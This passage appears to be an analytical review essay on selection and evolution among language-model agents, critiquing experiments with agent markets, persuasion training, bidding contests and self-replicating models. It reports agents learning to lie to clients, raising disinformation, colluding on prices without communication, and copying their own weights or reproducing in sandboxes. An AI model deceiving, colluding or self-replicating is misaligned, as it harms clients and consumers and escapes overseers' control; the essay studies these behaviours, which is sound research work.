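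The experiment therefore convincingly shows that selection can change a trait that the market does not price, but not that charging for tokens generally makes agents less accurate. It also doesn't test whether anyone can anticipate such side effects, because the researchers knew about this one when they designed the market, and correlations that nobody has measured are the greater worry.

### Sorting the founders

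The accuracy market replaced 0.74 agents per round, or about 18.5 over 25 rounds, slightly less than the whole population. The token market replaced 1.99 per round, or about 50 in total, two and a half times the population. Measured by population turnover, the runs were very short compared with Lenski's experiment, in which the bacteria go through more generations in a single day.

With so little turnover, much of the change may have come from sorting among the founders, which already differed because Claude had written each one separately. Suppose seven of the 20 founders always answered correctly and the other 13 never did, for an average accuracy of 35%. All 13 would go bankrupt in the third round. If their replacements inherited the behaviour of the seven, accuracy would be 100% from the fourth round on, even if no new prompt worked better than the best founder's. A typical run replaced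 more than 13 agents, so this sorting could in principle account for the whole rise in accuracy.

Selection among founding lineages was strong in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control despite equal turnover. The accuracy market kept an average of 5.1 lineages, close to the control's 6.7, but it replaced far fewer agents. By a rough calculation, random replacement at this slower rate would have left about ten lineages if the removals were spread evenly over the run. The difference suggests that the accuracy market also selected among founders, although a burst of early bankruptcies would also remove more lineages by chance.

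Biologists distinguish selection on variation that is present at the start from selection on new mutations. Burke (2023) explains in *Embracing Complexity* that most yeast evolution experiments begin with genetically identical cells, so any adaptation has to come from new mutations. If an experimenter instead mixes several strains that reproduce without sex, the strain with the best combination of genes takes over and the original variation disappears. The token market fits this second case well.

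In *The Dynamics of Adaptation to Stress from Standing Genetic Variation*, Ament-Velásquez, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022) observed how quickly this can happen. They crossed two yeast strains to create a varied population and let copies of it evolve without sex for up to 1,000 generations in four stressful environments. Some populations lost all their original variation in fewer than 30 generations. In the stronger of two lithium acetate solutions, all of the average fitness gain came in the first 100 generations. Biologists expect new mutations to be too rare to make much difference over so few generations.

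New variants are much more common in the market than in yeast, because Claude rewrites every prompt it copies, whereas most yeast cells inherit an almost exact copy of their parent's DNA. Rewriting could therefore have improved on the best founders even in 25 rounds. Accuracy rose in the control, which suggests that rewriting sometimes did so, although drift may have contributed to the rise.

Pilgrim and colleagues have published their data, prompts and transcripts, so other researchers could measure the two contributions. They could test the founders and the final agents on the same new problems, as Lenski's group compares evolved bacteria with thawed ancestors. They could then apply the Price equation to the whole run, treating each founder as a parent and its descendants in the last round as its offspring. The selection term would measure sorting among founders, and the transmission term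 would measure change within lineages, including any later selection among a founder's descendants. Starting new runs with 20 identical prompts would remove the initial variation.

### Competition without interaction

Pilgrim and colleagues say that the agents of the token market resemble the selfish agents that Hendrycks describes, because they keep their costs low while giving useless answers. The comparison holds in part, since these agents spread at the expense of whoever pays for the answers, without intending to. But the market paid 100 units for any number, even a wrong one, so the result also resembles the scheduling programs that succeeded by leaving out most of their work. The researchers acknowledge that inaccurate agents would be less likely to succeed if somebody checked the answers.

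The agents also cannot help, cheat or trade with one another. They compete only in that copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones, so the experiment cannot show whether selfish agents displace cooperative ones. The researchers left out interaction to exclude strategy and collusion. They also used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds. The experiment therefore shows that one set of conditions is sufficient for this kind of evolution, but not how common such conditions are. It used only one base model and one kind of task.

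*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of agents built to solve problems that no single agent in it can handle alone. Each agent has a fixed bid and two prompts, one that determines when it offers to act and one that determines what it does. At each step, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent therefore earns money by leaving the problem in a state that a later agent will pay to take over. Agents also pay rent, and the program removes those with negative wealth. New agents are either variations on rich agents or corrected versions of bankrupt ones.

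With Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, this population went from solving 15.9% of competition mathematics problems to solving 57.0% in its best run and 43.9% on average. An agent without restrictions solved 51.9%. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%. The average was 33.5% when the program stopped copying rich agents, and 26.0% when it stopped correcting bankrupt ones. The second result suggests that rewriting with knowledge of past failures contributed a great deal. None of the comparisons made survival random, so they don't show how much selection added.

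Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over the market for financial questions. They added an agent with access to every tool, while each of the other agents could use only one. The generalist's lineage expanded briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. An agent's earnings in this market depend on which other agents are present, whereas in the arithmetic market they depend only on the agent's own answers. Other agents' profits do still affect whether an agent in the arithmetic market becomes a parent.

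Pilgrim and colleagues suggest pricing both accuracy and token use as a next step. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a system that already does something similar. The system, RoboPhD, selects agents on their scores and average costs together. It counts spending above a chosen limit as extra errors, in proportion to the excess. Below the limit, an agent gains nothing by becoming cheaper. If the arithmetic market fined mistakes and charged only for tokens beyond the first 450, then up to that length agents could write out their working for free and selection would favour accuracy.

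## Agents that rewrite or retrain themselves under competition

In the arithmetic market, an agent kept the same prompt while it stayed solvent, and the population changed only when new agents replaced bankrupt ones. Pilgrim and colleagues discuss three related experiments in which agents compete but the losers stay in the population. The agents change by training on their successes, rewriting their own instructions, or receiving new guidance from another model.

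Agents in these experiments compete and often become more deceptive, but each has exactly one successor, its own later version. In the Price equation, the selection term for agents is therefore zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. People understandably cite the results as evidence of selection, because they fit the claim that "Competition creates misaligned AI agents", which is how Hendrycks (2024) sums up part of his argument in a set of lecture slides. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how feedback shapes individual models than to selection for deceptive beliefs across a population.

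### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes its messages more harmful. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to write persuasive messages that stayed true to the source.

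The model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, and each chose one of the two. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the more popular message and the reasoning behind it. A variant called text feedback also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models then competed against the untrained ones on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. It counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback.

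| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with harmful content, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%, populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%, populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
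| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%, unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%, unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou report their headline figures as relative changes, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. For example, they pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. The largest effect, the near tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, does come from a single model and method.

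The gains in persuasiveness seem to hold with human audiences. Thirty-eight participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience.

It is less clear whether the harmful content produced the gains. In the sales setting, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but won barely more contests. In the social media setting, Llama won more contests but produced less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With this audience, harmful content rose in 13 of 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, compared with 18 for the original audience, although the gains in success were mostly larger. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every combination with both audiences, so the evidence that training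 increases harmful content is strongest for those two.

Comparing the trained model with an untrained one also doesn't show how much of the change comes from competition, because training a model on its own messages may change what it writes regardless of which messages the experimenter keeps. Training a control model on a randomly chosen message from each pair would measure this effect, just as random survival measures mutation bias.

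Selection in this design acts on messages. The audience picks one of two, and the winning message influences what the model writes later. Soubki and colleagues' version of the Price equation, which treats a model's possible responses as the population, would fit this design well. Selection on messages doesn't imply that a deceptive agent would displace an honest one, because the trained and untrained models never compete for survival.

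### One revision in a bidding contest

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 and needs 21 days, while the other charges $6,500 and needs 10. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the facts, but its findings don't affect who wins.

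After a session, one bidder learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback, and rewrites its own instructions once. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and compared each bidder's results before and after the revision. The table gives averages over the six models when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
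| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one lie | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contained a lie | 48% | 63% |

All three figures rose for every model. But the agents already lied in most sessions before revising anything, so revision mainly made an existing behavior more frequent.

The "before" figures are also hard to interpret. They are identical to those Ying and colleagues report for bidders who send a single message. With only one message per session, the share of sessions with a lie should equal the share of turns with a lie, but they are 88% and 48%. The client is instructed to name a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the experiments with longer debates. In the single-message sessions they add up to 20% at most. The increase from 6% to 37% is therefore poor evidence of how much the revision helped.

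In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers steered the revision by advising some agents to win by any means and others to compete without lying. They then tried the strategies that agents had developed in one scenario in the other nine. Gemini and Qwen won every time with the deceptive advice, while Qwen won 67% of the time with the honest advice. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does.

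However, Gemini and Kimi still lied in about 40% of their turns after being advised not to lie. They made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 when they revised their instructions without advice. All the agents in this test also had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of deceptive agent, and Gemini won every contract in the main test after the advice not to lie.

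Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few users of another strategy cannot displace it. Testing this requires a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers, and a rule that gives successful bidders more copies. One agent revising its instructions once cannot show such stability. The result would probably also depend on whether clients found out about missed deadlines, which they never do in this experiment.

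### The same advice for two sellers

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied two GPT-5.2 agents that each set the price of one product. Each agent saw its own costs, sales and profits, but only the price of its rival's product. The agents could not exchange messages, so they could coordinate only through their prices.

Each market runs for 30 periods. Another model, the optimiser, then reads the agents' records and rewrites a page of guidance that both agents receive. It revises the guidance after each record, and with two agents in four markets this makes eight revisions per round and 24 over three rounds. For comparison, Tian used the same agents before the first revision, when the guidance read "(no extra instruction)".

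Total profit did not change significantly, but the agents' individual profits were closer after the third round than at the start to their shares of the profit under a monopoly, in which one owner sets both prices (p = 0.0303). Two measures and three rounds allow up to six comparisons with the start, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. The agents maintained the more stable pricing in four new markets.

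The evolved guidance shows how the sellers coordinated. It advises them to consider the gap between their price and the rival's, to avoid identical prices, and to "ratchet" upwards when the rival's price rises. Two sellers who follow this advice can raise prices together without agreeing to do so.

The agents charged more than competition would predict even before the revisions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had found the same with hand-written prompts. Prices were higher when the prompt emphasised long-run profit than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales.

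The optimiser's task was to increase the sellers' combined profit, and it gave both sellers the same advice, more like a consultant shared by two shops than a source of competition between them. A better test of the effects of competition would give each seller its own optimiser, tasked with increasing only that seller's profit. Each revision also replaced the one before, so there was no selection among variants. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) accordingly places the experiment among systems in which the agents change while the market's rules stay fixed.

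### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, separate selection from learning in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses between two actions, A and B. In every generation only one of them pays off, and it is the same one for everybody. Individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. Suppose A pays off with probability *p*, and the members of a lineage choose A with probability *f*. The lineage's expected growth, on a logarithmic scale, then falls short of the maximum by

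loss = *p* ln(*p* / *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*))

The loss is zero when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other action was the right one.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, choice A used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60%. A lineage that still chooses A 40% of the time has a loss of 0.081, which means it grows about 8% less per generation than an adapted lineage. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 has the new behaviour. The population can catch up in three ways.

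- In Darwinian change, nobody alters their behaviour. The adapted lineage leaves more offspring and eventually takes over.
- In Lamarckian change, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one.
- In agent-directed change, individuals also generate variants of their own behaviour, keep the one that an evaluator ranks highest, and learn from there. The agent decides how many variants to try.

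Eliminating 99% of the loss took an average of 145 generations with Darwinian change, 22 with Lamarckian change, and 6.2 with agent-directed change and one variant per generation. In the Lamarckian case, the gap after 22 generations is 0.9²², or about a tenth, of its original size. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about 1% of its original value.

Darwinian change is slow mostly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. The population needs about 125 generations to eliminate the first 90% of the loss and only 20 more to reach 99%. If nobody has the new behaviour at the start, Darwinian change never starts, because the model has no mutation, but learning still works. The ranking also depends on how well individuals learn. In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

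None of the three experiments on competition involves Darwinian change among agents. El and Zou's models and Tian's sellers carry forward what a training procedure or an optimiser has learned, which is closest to Lamarckian change. Ying and colleagues' bidders have more control because they decide what to revise, but they produce only one new version, which nobody compares with alternatives. Self-improving coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer to agent-directed change.

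The distinction matters for safety because learning and selection can have different targets. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour, such as choosing A 55% of the time when 60% is best. Learning and search then lead the agent to 55%, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Selection still depends on actual payoffs, so it favours any individuals who choose A 60% of the time. But their advantage over agents at 55% is only about a sixteenth of their advantage over the old behaviour, so they spread that much more slowly. A client who cannot check a bidder's claims is an evaluator of this kind. Bidders learn to sound suited to the contract, and in Ying and colleagues' experiment no later outcome corrects them.

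### How to tell them apart

An experimenter could separate these processes by independently controlling whether agents learn their results and whether results affect survival, which gives four versions of the experiment. Suppose 20 bidding agents compete for contracts. In every round, a program replaces two of them with rewritten copies of others, and the agents that stay revise their own instructions. The same model produces every revision.

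| Does the rewriting model see the results? | Which agents survive and leave copies? | What can change the amount of lying? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Random agents | Mutation bias and drift |
| No | Agents with the most contracts | Mutation bias, drift and selection |
| Yes | Random agents | Mutation bias, drift and learning |
| Yes | Agents with the most contracts | All four |

Suppose the share of turns containing a lie starts at 50% and ends at 52% with neither feedback nor selection. If it ends at 54% with selection alone and 70% with feedback alone, learning is responsible for most of the change. If those last two figures are swapped, selection is responsible for most of it. Pilgrim and colleagues' markets resemble the version with selection alone, except that their surviving agents did not revise their prompts.

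An experimenter would distinguish Lamarckian from agent-directed change by keeping the feedback the same and varying who controls the search. In some runs, the program would set the number of drafts and apply a fixed rule for choosing one. In others, the agent would decide how many drafts to try in practice bids and which to keep. Both kinds of run need the same average number of drafts, since otherwise the agent might do better only because it tried more.

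### Pressure without selection

The three experiments are reasonable evidence that optimising agents for success can encourage unwanted behaviour that nobody requested, especially when the judge cannot check the facts. They are weaker evidence about selection among agents, because an agent may respond to competition long before it has been copied.

Even agents that nobody retrains respond this way. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents' instructions told them to make a profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and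 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email. Researchers who begin an experiment with such agents need to measure how the agents behave under competition before attributing their deception to evolution.

Economic pressure and selection can also push behaviour in opposite directions. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents under economic pressure chose harmful content, apparently because they overestimated what it would earn. Across models and conditions, agents that chose less of it tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.37. Gemma models chose the most harmful content, in 72% to 89% of cases, and had some of the lowest returns because removals wiped out their gains. Selecting the highest earners to be copied would probably have reduced the harmful behaviour that the pressure produced.

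## Language models that reproduce

In the experiments so far, software outside the model did the copying. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tests whether a language model can produce its own offspring. It defines life as a system that reproduces and meets Lewontin's three conditions. Most of its experiments used models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, whereas even small chatbots have hundreds of millions. Models this small can learn to write out one text and little else, but they train quickly enough that a researcher can build a new one for every member of every generation.

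The simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its weights. Researchers have reported agents doing this in tests. But a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve, because it has no variation.

### A text with two uses

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. The machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build the offspring and then copies into the offspring. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their daughter cells.

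In Hintze's version, the description is an inherited text that works as a program. A sandbox runs the program, which trains a new model on that same text. The new model learns to write the text out when prompted, and its output becomes its offspring's text. The sandbox picks each character at random according to the model's probabilities, so the output sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations. The sandbox has no network access, and an offspring cannot read its parent's weights, so it can inherit only through the text.

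In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network to output its own weights. When they also trained it to classify images, its classification improved at the expense of its ability to copy itself.

To check for heredity, Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and collected 20 offspring texts in each. In each generation, 14 or 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and every error in the others broke the program. Hintze then added about 1,000 characters of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. An error in a comment changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change. One of those offspring then passed it on to all 20 of its own. The system therefore has variation and heredity, although most mutations are lethal.

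### Selection for accurate copying

For the main population experiment, Hintze designed a poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its text included 48 lines that together determined the model's size and how it trained. An error in one of these lines changed the settings a little but left the program working.

Each of the 100 models in a generation had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the model used up *C* trillion of them, and each offspring cost another trillion, so a working model left

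offspring = 40 − *C*, rounded down.

The sandbox then drew the next generation of 100 at random from all the offspring. Nobody scored the models. A model could gain an advantage only by training with fewer resources, which left room for more offspring, or by copying more accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

After 16 generations, on average, 92% of a working model's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

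| | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With one mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The earlier mutation enlarged the model. This increased the compute needed for training and reduced the number of offspring, but so many more of them were exact copies that the mutation spread anyway. The later mutation made the model learn faster, which improved accuracy and reduced the compute needed.

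The experiment followed a single population and had no neutral control. Drift is still an unlikely explanation, even though only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3. At 5.5% accuracy, the ancestor would leave 1.3 exact copies on average, so the mutant that left 12 had roughly a ninefold advantage. In a population of ten, drift overwhelms only advantages below about 10%. More runs would show whether equally good mutations arise in other populations or whether those populations die out in the early bottleneck.

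A neutral control would also need a different design here. Random survival would not remove selection for copying, because a model that cannot copy itself leaves no descendants under any survival rule. The experimenter would instead have to give every working model the same number of working offspring.

### A cheap and sterile variant

In an earlier experiment with the same ancestor, Hintze had the sandbox draw parents with a probability proportional to 1/*C* instead, so models that used fewer resources in training became parents more often. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained because its settings were damaged took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

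The sandbox's rule for choosing parents rewarded speed as a stand-in for reproductive success, much as the scheduling evaluator rewarded throughput without checking that every transaction was included. A sterile bacterium cannot take over a flask, because it leaves no daughter cells. The extinction was therefore a result of the sandbox's rule, and selection for speed does not have to cause extinction.

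In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021), each program could reproduce only after it had trained a small network to write out the program's own text. It then started two offspring with altered settings. At most 16 programs could run at once, so fast learners tended to crowd out slow ones. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

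A 1967 experiment with molecules by Sol Spiegelman's group had the same safeguard. The group mixed the RNA of a virus with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into fresh ingredients. Short molecules take less time to copy, so they took over. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the site that the enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. Mutants without that site would have been even shorter, but the enzyme would not have copied them. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* makes this point when it warns against treating the shrinkage as trivial.

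### What happens to content that selection ignores

Hintze next added other content to the inherited text and followed three lineages for up to 300 steps. At each step, a program tested some of the current model's offspring and continued with the best one, even if it was worse than its parent.

One text contained a short story and another contained 100 facts written as questions and answers. In both lineages, the program favoured accurate copying that used few resources and ignored the added content. The third text contained a controller, a string of 64 letters that steers a simple agent in a game. The agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, which it can do perfectly only by remembering what it has seen. In this lineage, the program selected only for the game score.

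The controller started with 47.5% of trials correct, about as good as random letters. Within 8 steps it passed 77.5%, the best score possible without memory, and at step 107 it was perfect. Hintze had designed the models to vary the controller more than the rest of their text, changing about 4 of its 64 letters per offspring. The same procedure without any language model, run in 30 simulated lineages, improved about as fast. The result shows that a language model can carry and pass on an evolving trait, but the model's knowledge of language did not help the search.

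The unselected content decayed. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly, down from 100. Most of the changes garbled the question, as in "Sporo played at Wimbledon?". If lines kept changing at that rate, half of them would have changed after about 690 steps. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282.

Even the copying machinery decayed in the controller lineage, where selection depended only on the game score. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy. Another, at step 97, damaged the mechanism that varied the controller, leaving it unable to write three of the twelve possible letters.

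Drift only partly explains what happened to the story, although Hintze summarises these results as drift. Two deletions removed much of its text, and a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy, so selection for lower resource use favoured them, just as it favoured Spiegelman's shortened RNA. The resources needed to make a copy in this lineage fell more than 20,000-fold. The same selection removed the model's attention layer, which lets a language model relate each part of a text to earlier parts. The model could work without this layer because memorising one fixed text requires only storing which character goes in each position.

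A lineage with one member per step might seem unusually exposed to drift, but for content with no effect on fitness, population size makes no difference to the long-run rate of change. If each copy has a probability *μ* of a new neutral mutation, a population of *N* produces *Nμ* of them per generation. Each has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over, so the rate is

*Nμ* × 1/*N* = *μ*.

Unselected text should therefore decay in large populations too, at a speed that depends on the error rate. But population size matters for slightly harmful mutations, which selection removes more reliably in a large population.

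The kind of decay probably depends on the models being tiny, since they memorise characters and make spelling errors. When a large model rewrites a text, it moves the text towards an attractor, as in the copying chains, so neglected content might stay fluent while its meaning changed.

### When the weights are inherited

Hintze also reversed the arrangement, so that the offspring inherited its parent's weights directly, without training, and the text the model wrote contained the instructions for copying and mutating those weights. An error in the text could affect how a model built its offspring, but only changes to the weights could be inherited. The text also contained a controller for the block game, and each additional trial the controller handled correctly raised a model's expected number of offspring by 20%.

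This is the best replicated of Hintze's experiments, with 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates. Each population could run for up to 5,000 generations, but 18 stopped early because they became too slow to simulate. Average accuracy in the game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, depending on the mutation rate. The best population reached 77%, which is not close to a perfect controller.

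The share of working models fell over time, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, which changed an average of about one of the 10,761 weights per offspring, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. The instructions for copying took up about 70% of the text, so a mutation that changed the text was much more likely to break reproduction than to improve the controller. At the lowest rate, only about 3% of offspring had any changed weight, so selection had little variation to act on.

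Twelve populations at the highest rate avoided extinction because they stopped mutating. In each, nearly the same two-character change to the text had disabled the instruction that alters the weights. Every later offspring was an exact copy, so evolution stopped.

A model that never mutates can spread without being any better at the game. Suppose a fifth of a mutating model's offspring do not work. The model that never mutates then leaves 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as many working offspring, which is a larger advantage than handling one more trial correctly. In 80 further populations, Hintze gave zero fitness to offspring identical to their parents. This did not make mutations less harmful, and all 80 populations died out.

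### How general is selection for perfect copying?

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reported much the same result in Avida, a system of self-copying programs that are not language models. Populations adapted best in the long run at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation, but when the rate could evolve, it ended far lower. In direct contests, programs that never mutated beat otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate all 50 times, in fewer than 40 generations. The programs without mutation benefited at once from avoiding harmful mutations, while the mutating programs would have benefited only later.

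The outcome depends on how hard improvements are to reach. Clune and colleagues also built simple environments in which they controlled whether a population had to cross a fitness valley, a series of worse variants that leads to a better one. Near-optimal mutation rates evolved where there was no valley or only a narrow one. With a wider valley, rates evolved well below the optimum, although in 250 short contests in that environment, the mutating lineage took over the population 238 times and the non-mutating one only twice. Quick access to useful mutations can therefore outweigh the tendency of selection to favor perfect copying.

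Hintze's task also never changed. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that theory predicts lower mutation rates in constant environments, because a well-adapted population has little to gain from new variants. But a changing task might not have been enough to sustain mutation. In Avida's more complex environments, mutation rates still evolved below the optimum when Clune and colleagues periodically changed which functions earned a reward.

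In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced organisms' mutation rates to zero, since most mutations with an effect are harmful. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* gives two reasons: some mutations are beneficial, and accurate copying takes time and energy. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* describes another explanation, the drift barrier. Once mutations are rare, preventing a few more of them improves fitness so little that drift overwhelms the advantage. In Hintze's weight-copying populations, accurate copying took no extra time or energy and a single change reduced the mutation rate to zero, so neither the demands of accuracy nor the drift barrier prevented it.

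When each model has to learn the text by training, greater accuracy means fewer offspring. In the population that reached 92%, a model with 25 offspring leaves about 23 exact copies. Perfect copying would add 2, but each additional trillion operations of training removes one offspring. Perfect copying would therefore be an advantage only if it took less than about 2 trillion additional operations. The sandbox set the number of offspring lost per trillion operations, and it also required each character to be chosen partly at random. If the sandbox had always taken the most probable character, a model that had learned its text well would have made no errors.

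The controller lineage shows that variation confined to a useful part of the text can produce steady adaptation. It does not show that a population would keep such a mechanism, because models with different mutation rates never competed. The program also picked the best-scoring of 20 offspring at each step, which gives parents with varied offspring an advantage they would not have under random survival.

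### Would larger models tolerate mutation better?

A network with 10,761 weights has little redundancy, so its fragility may not generalize to large models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made random changes to the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The share of changes that improved performance on reasoning tasks rose with model size. If that held for inherited mutations, large models would produce many more useful variants for selection to act on.

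Gan and Isola's largest gains came from testing thousands of altered models, keeping the best 50 and having them vote on each answer. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected the best variants and had them vote as before. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised a model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of variants with altered weights. Much of the gain therefore comes from varied answers, selection and voting, and does not require a special supply of good mutations in the weights.

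An altered model that scores better by itself could still pass its improvement on. But both studies tested only a single round of changes, not whether improvements accumulate over generations or whether the models could still copy themselves. Gan and Isola found that the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so a lineage selected on one task might lose its other abilities even faster than it would through drift. Whether larger models would avoid meltdown is still unknown.

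### Teaching a real model's offspring

A pretrained model has learned far more than it could write out in one inherited text. Hintze therefore tested a form of reproduction in which the parent, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, generates a large body of text and a new model, starting from random weights, learns from it. The new model also learns the inherited text, which contains the instructions for repeating the process. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest models of its kind at about 0.6 billion weights, was too small to write such instructions itself, so Hintze first trained it to reproduce them.

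The offspring learned the inherited text well. After training on 2 billion tokens, 13 of the 16 copies that Hintze tested worked, and 11 of those were exact. General ability passed on much less completely. Hintze measured it on seven standard tests as

recovery = (offspring's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

On a four-choice test, for example, guessing scores 25%. If the parent scored 65% and the offspring 39.4%, recovery would be 14.4 / 40, or 0.36. Hintze found this average recovery at 2 billion tokens. In Hintze's tests, the offspring answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, and the parent answered 79. The offspring kept half of the facts its parent was most confident about and a quarter of the others.

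Short training probably explains some of this loss. Qwen3's developers trained the original on about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the limit is uncertain.

The experiment also covers barely more than one generation. A grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens of one offspring's text, and it produced no working offspring. Neither did an offspring trained on the same amount of the parent's text, so the failure may be due to the small amount of training. Sustained reproduction, let alone evolution, has not been demonstrated for a model of this size.

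Theory suggests that later generations would lose more. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that in a simple model of learning from a parent's output, knowledge changes exactly as in the Wright-Fisher model, with rare items usually disappearing first. Adding genuine data in each generation slows the loss, as immigration does in a small population. What matters is mainly the number of genuine samples, *m*, and hardly at all their share of the training data. As long as they are a small minority, the diversity that remains in the long run is

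2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

of the original. One genuine sample per generation preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve about 95%. Protecting a particular rare item takes far more. If it occurs once in 10,000 samples, even 10,000 genuine samples per generation give it only a 63% chance of appearing.

The offspring models in Hintze's experiment received no genuine data apart from the inherited text. Isolating the lineage therefore partly caused the steady loss of unselected knowledge, and an outside source of genuine data could slow that loss without any selection. In one of Gilestro's tests, an image-generating network trained on its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was genuine.

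### The cost of a generation

Training the offspring on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, for $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and Hintze estimates that it could then answer 57 of the 100 factual questions. Training a generation of 100 models on that many tokens would take one consumer card about four and a half years.

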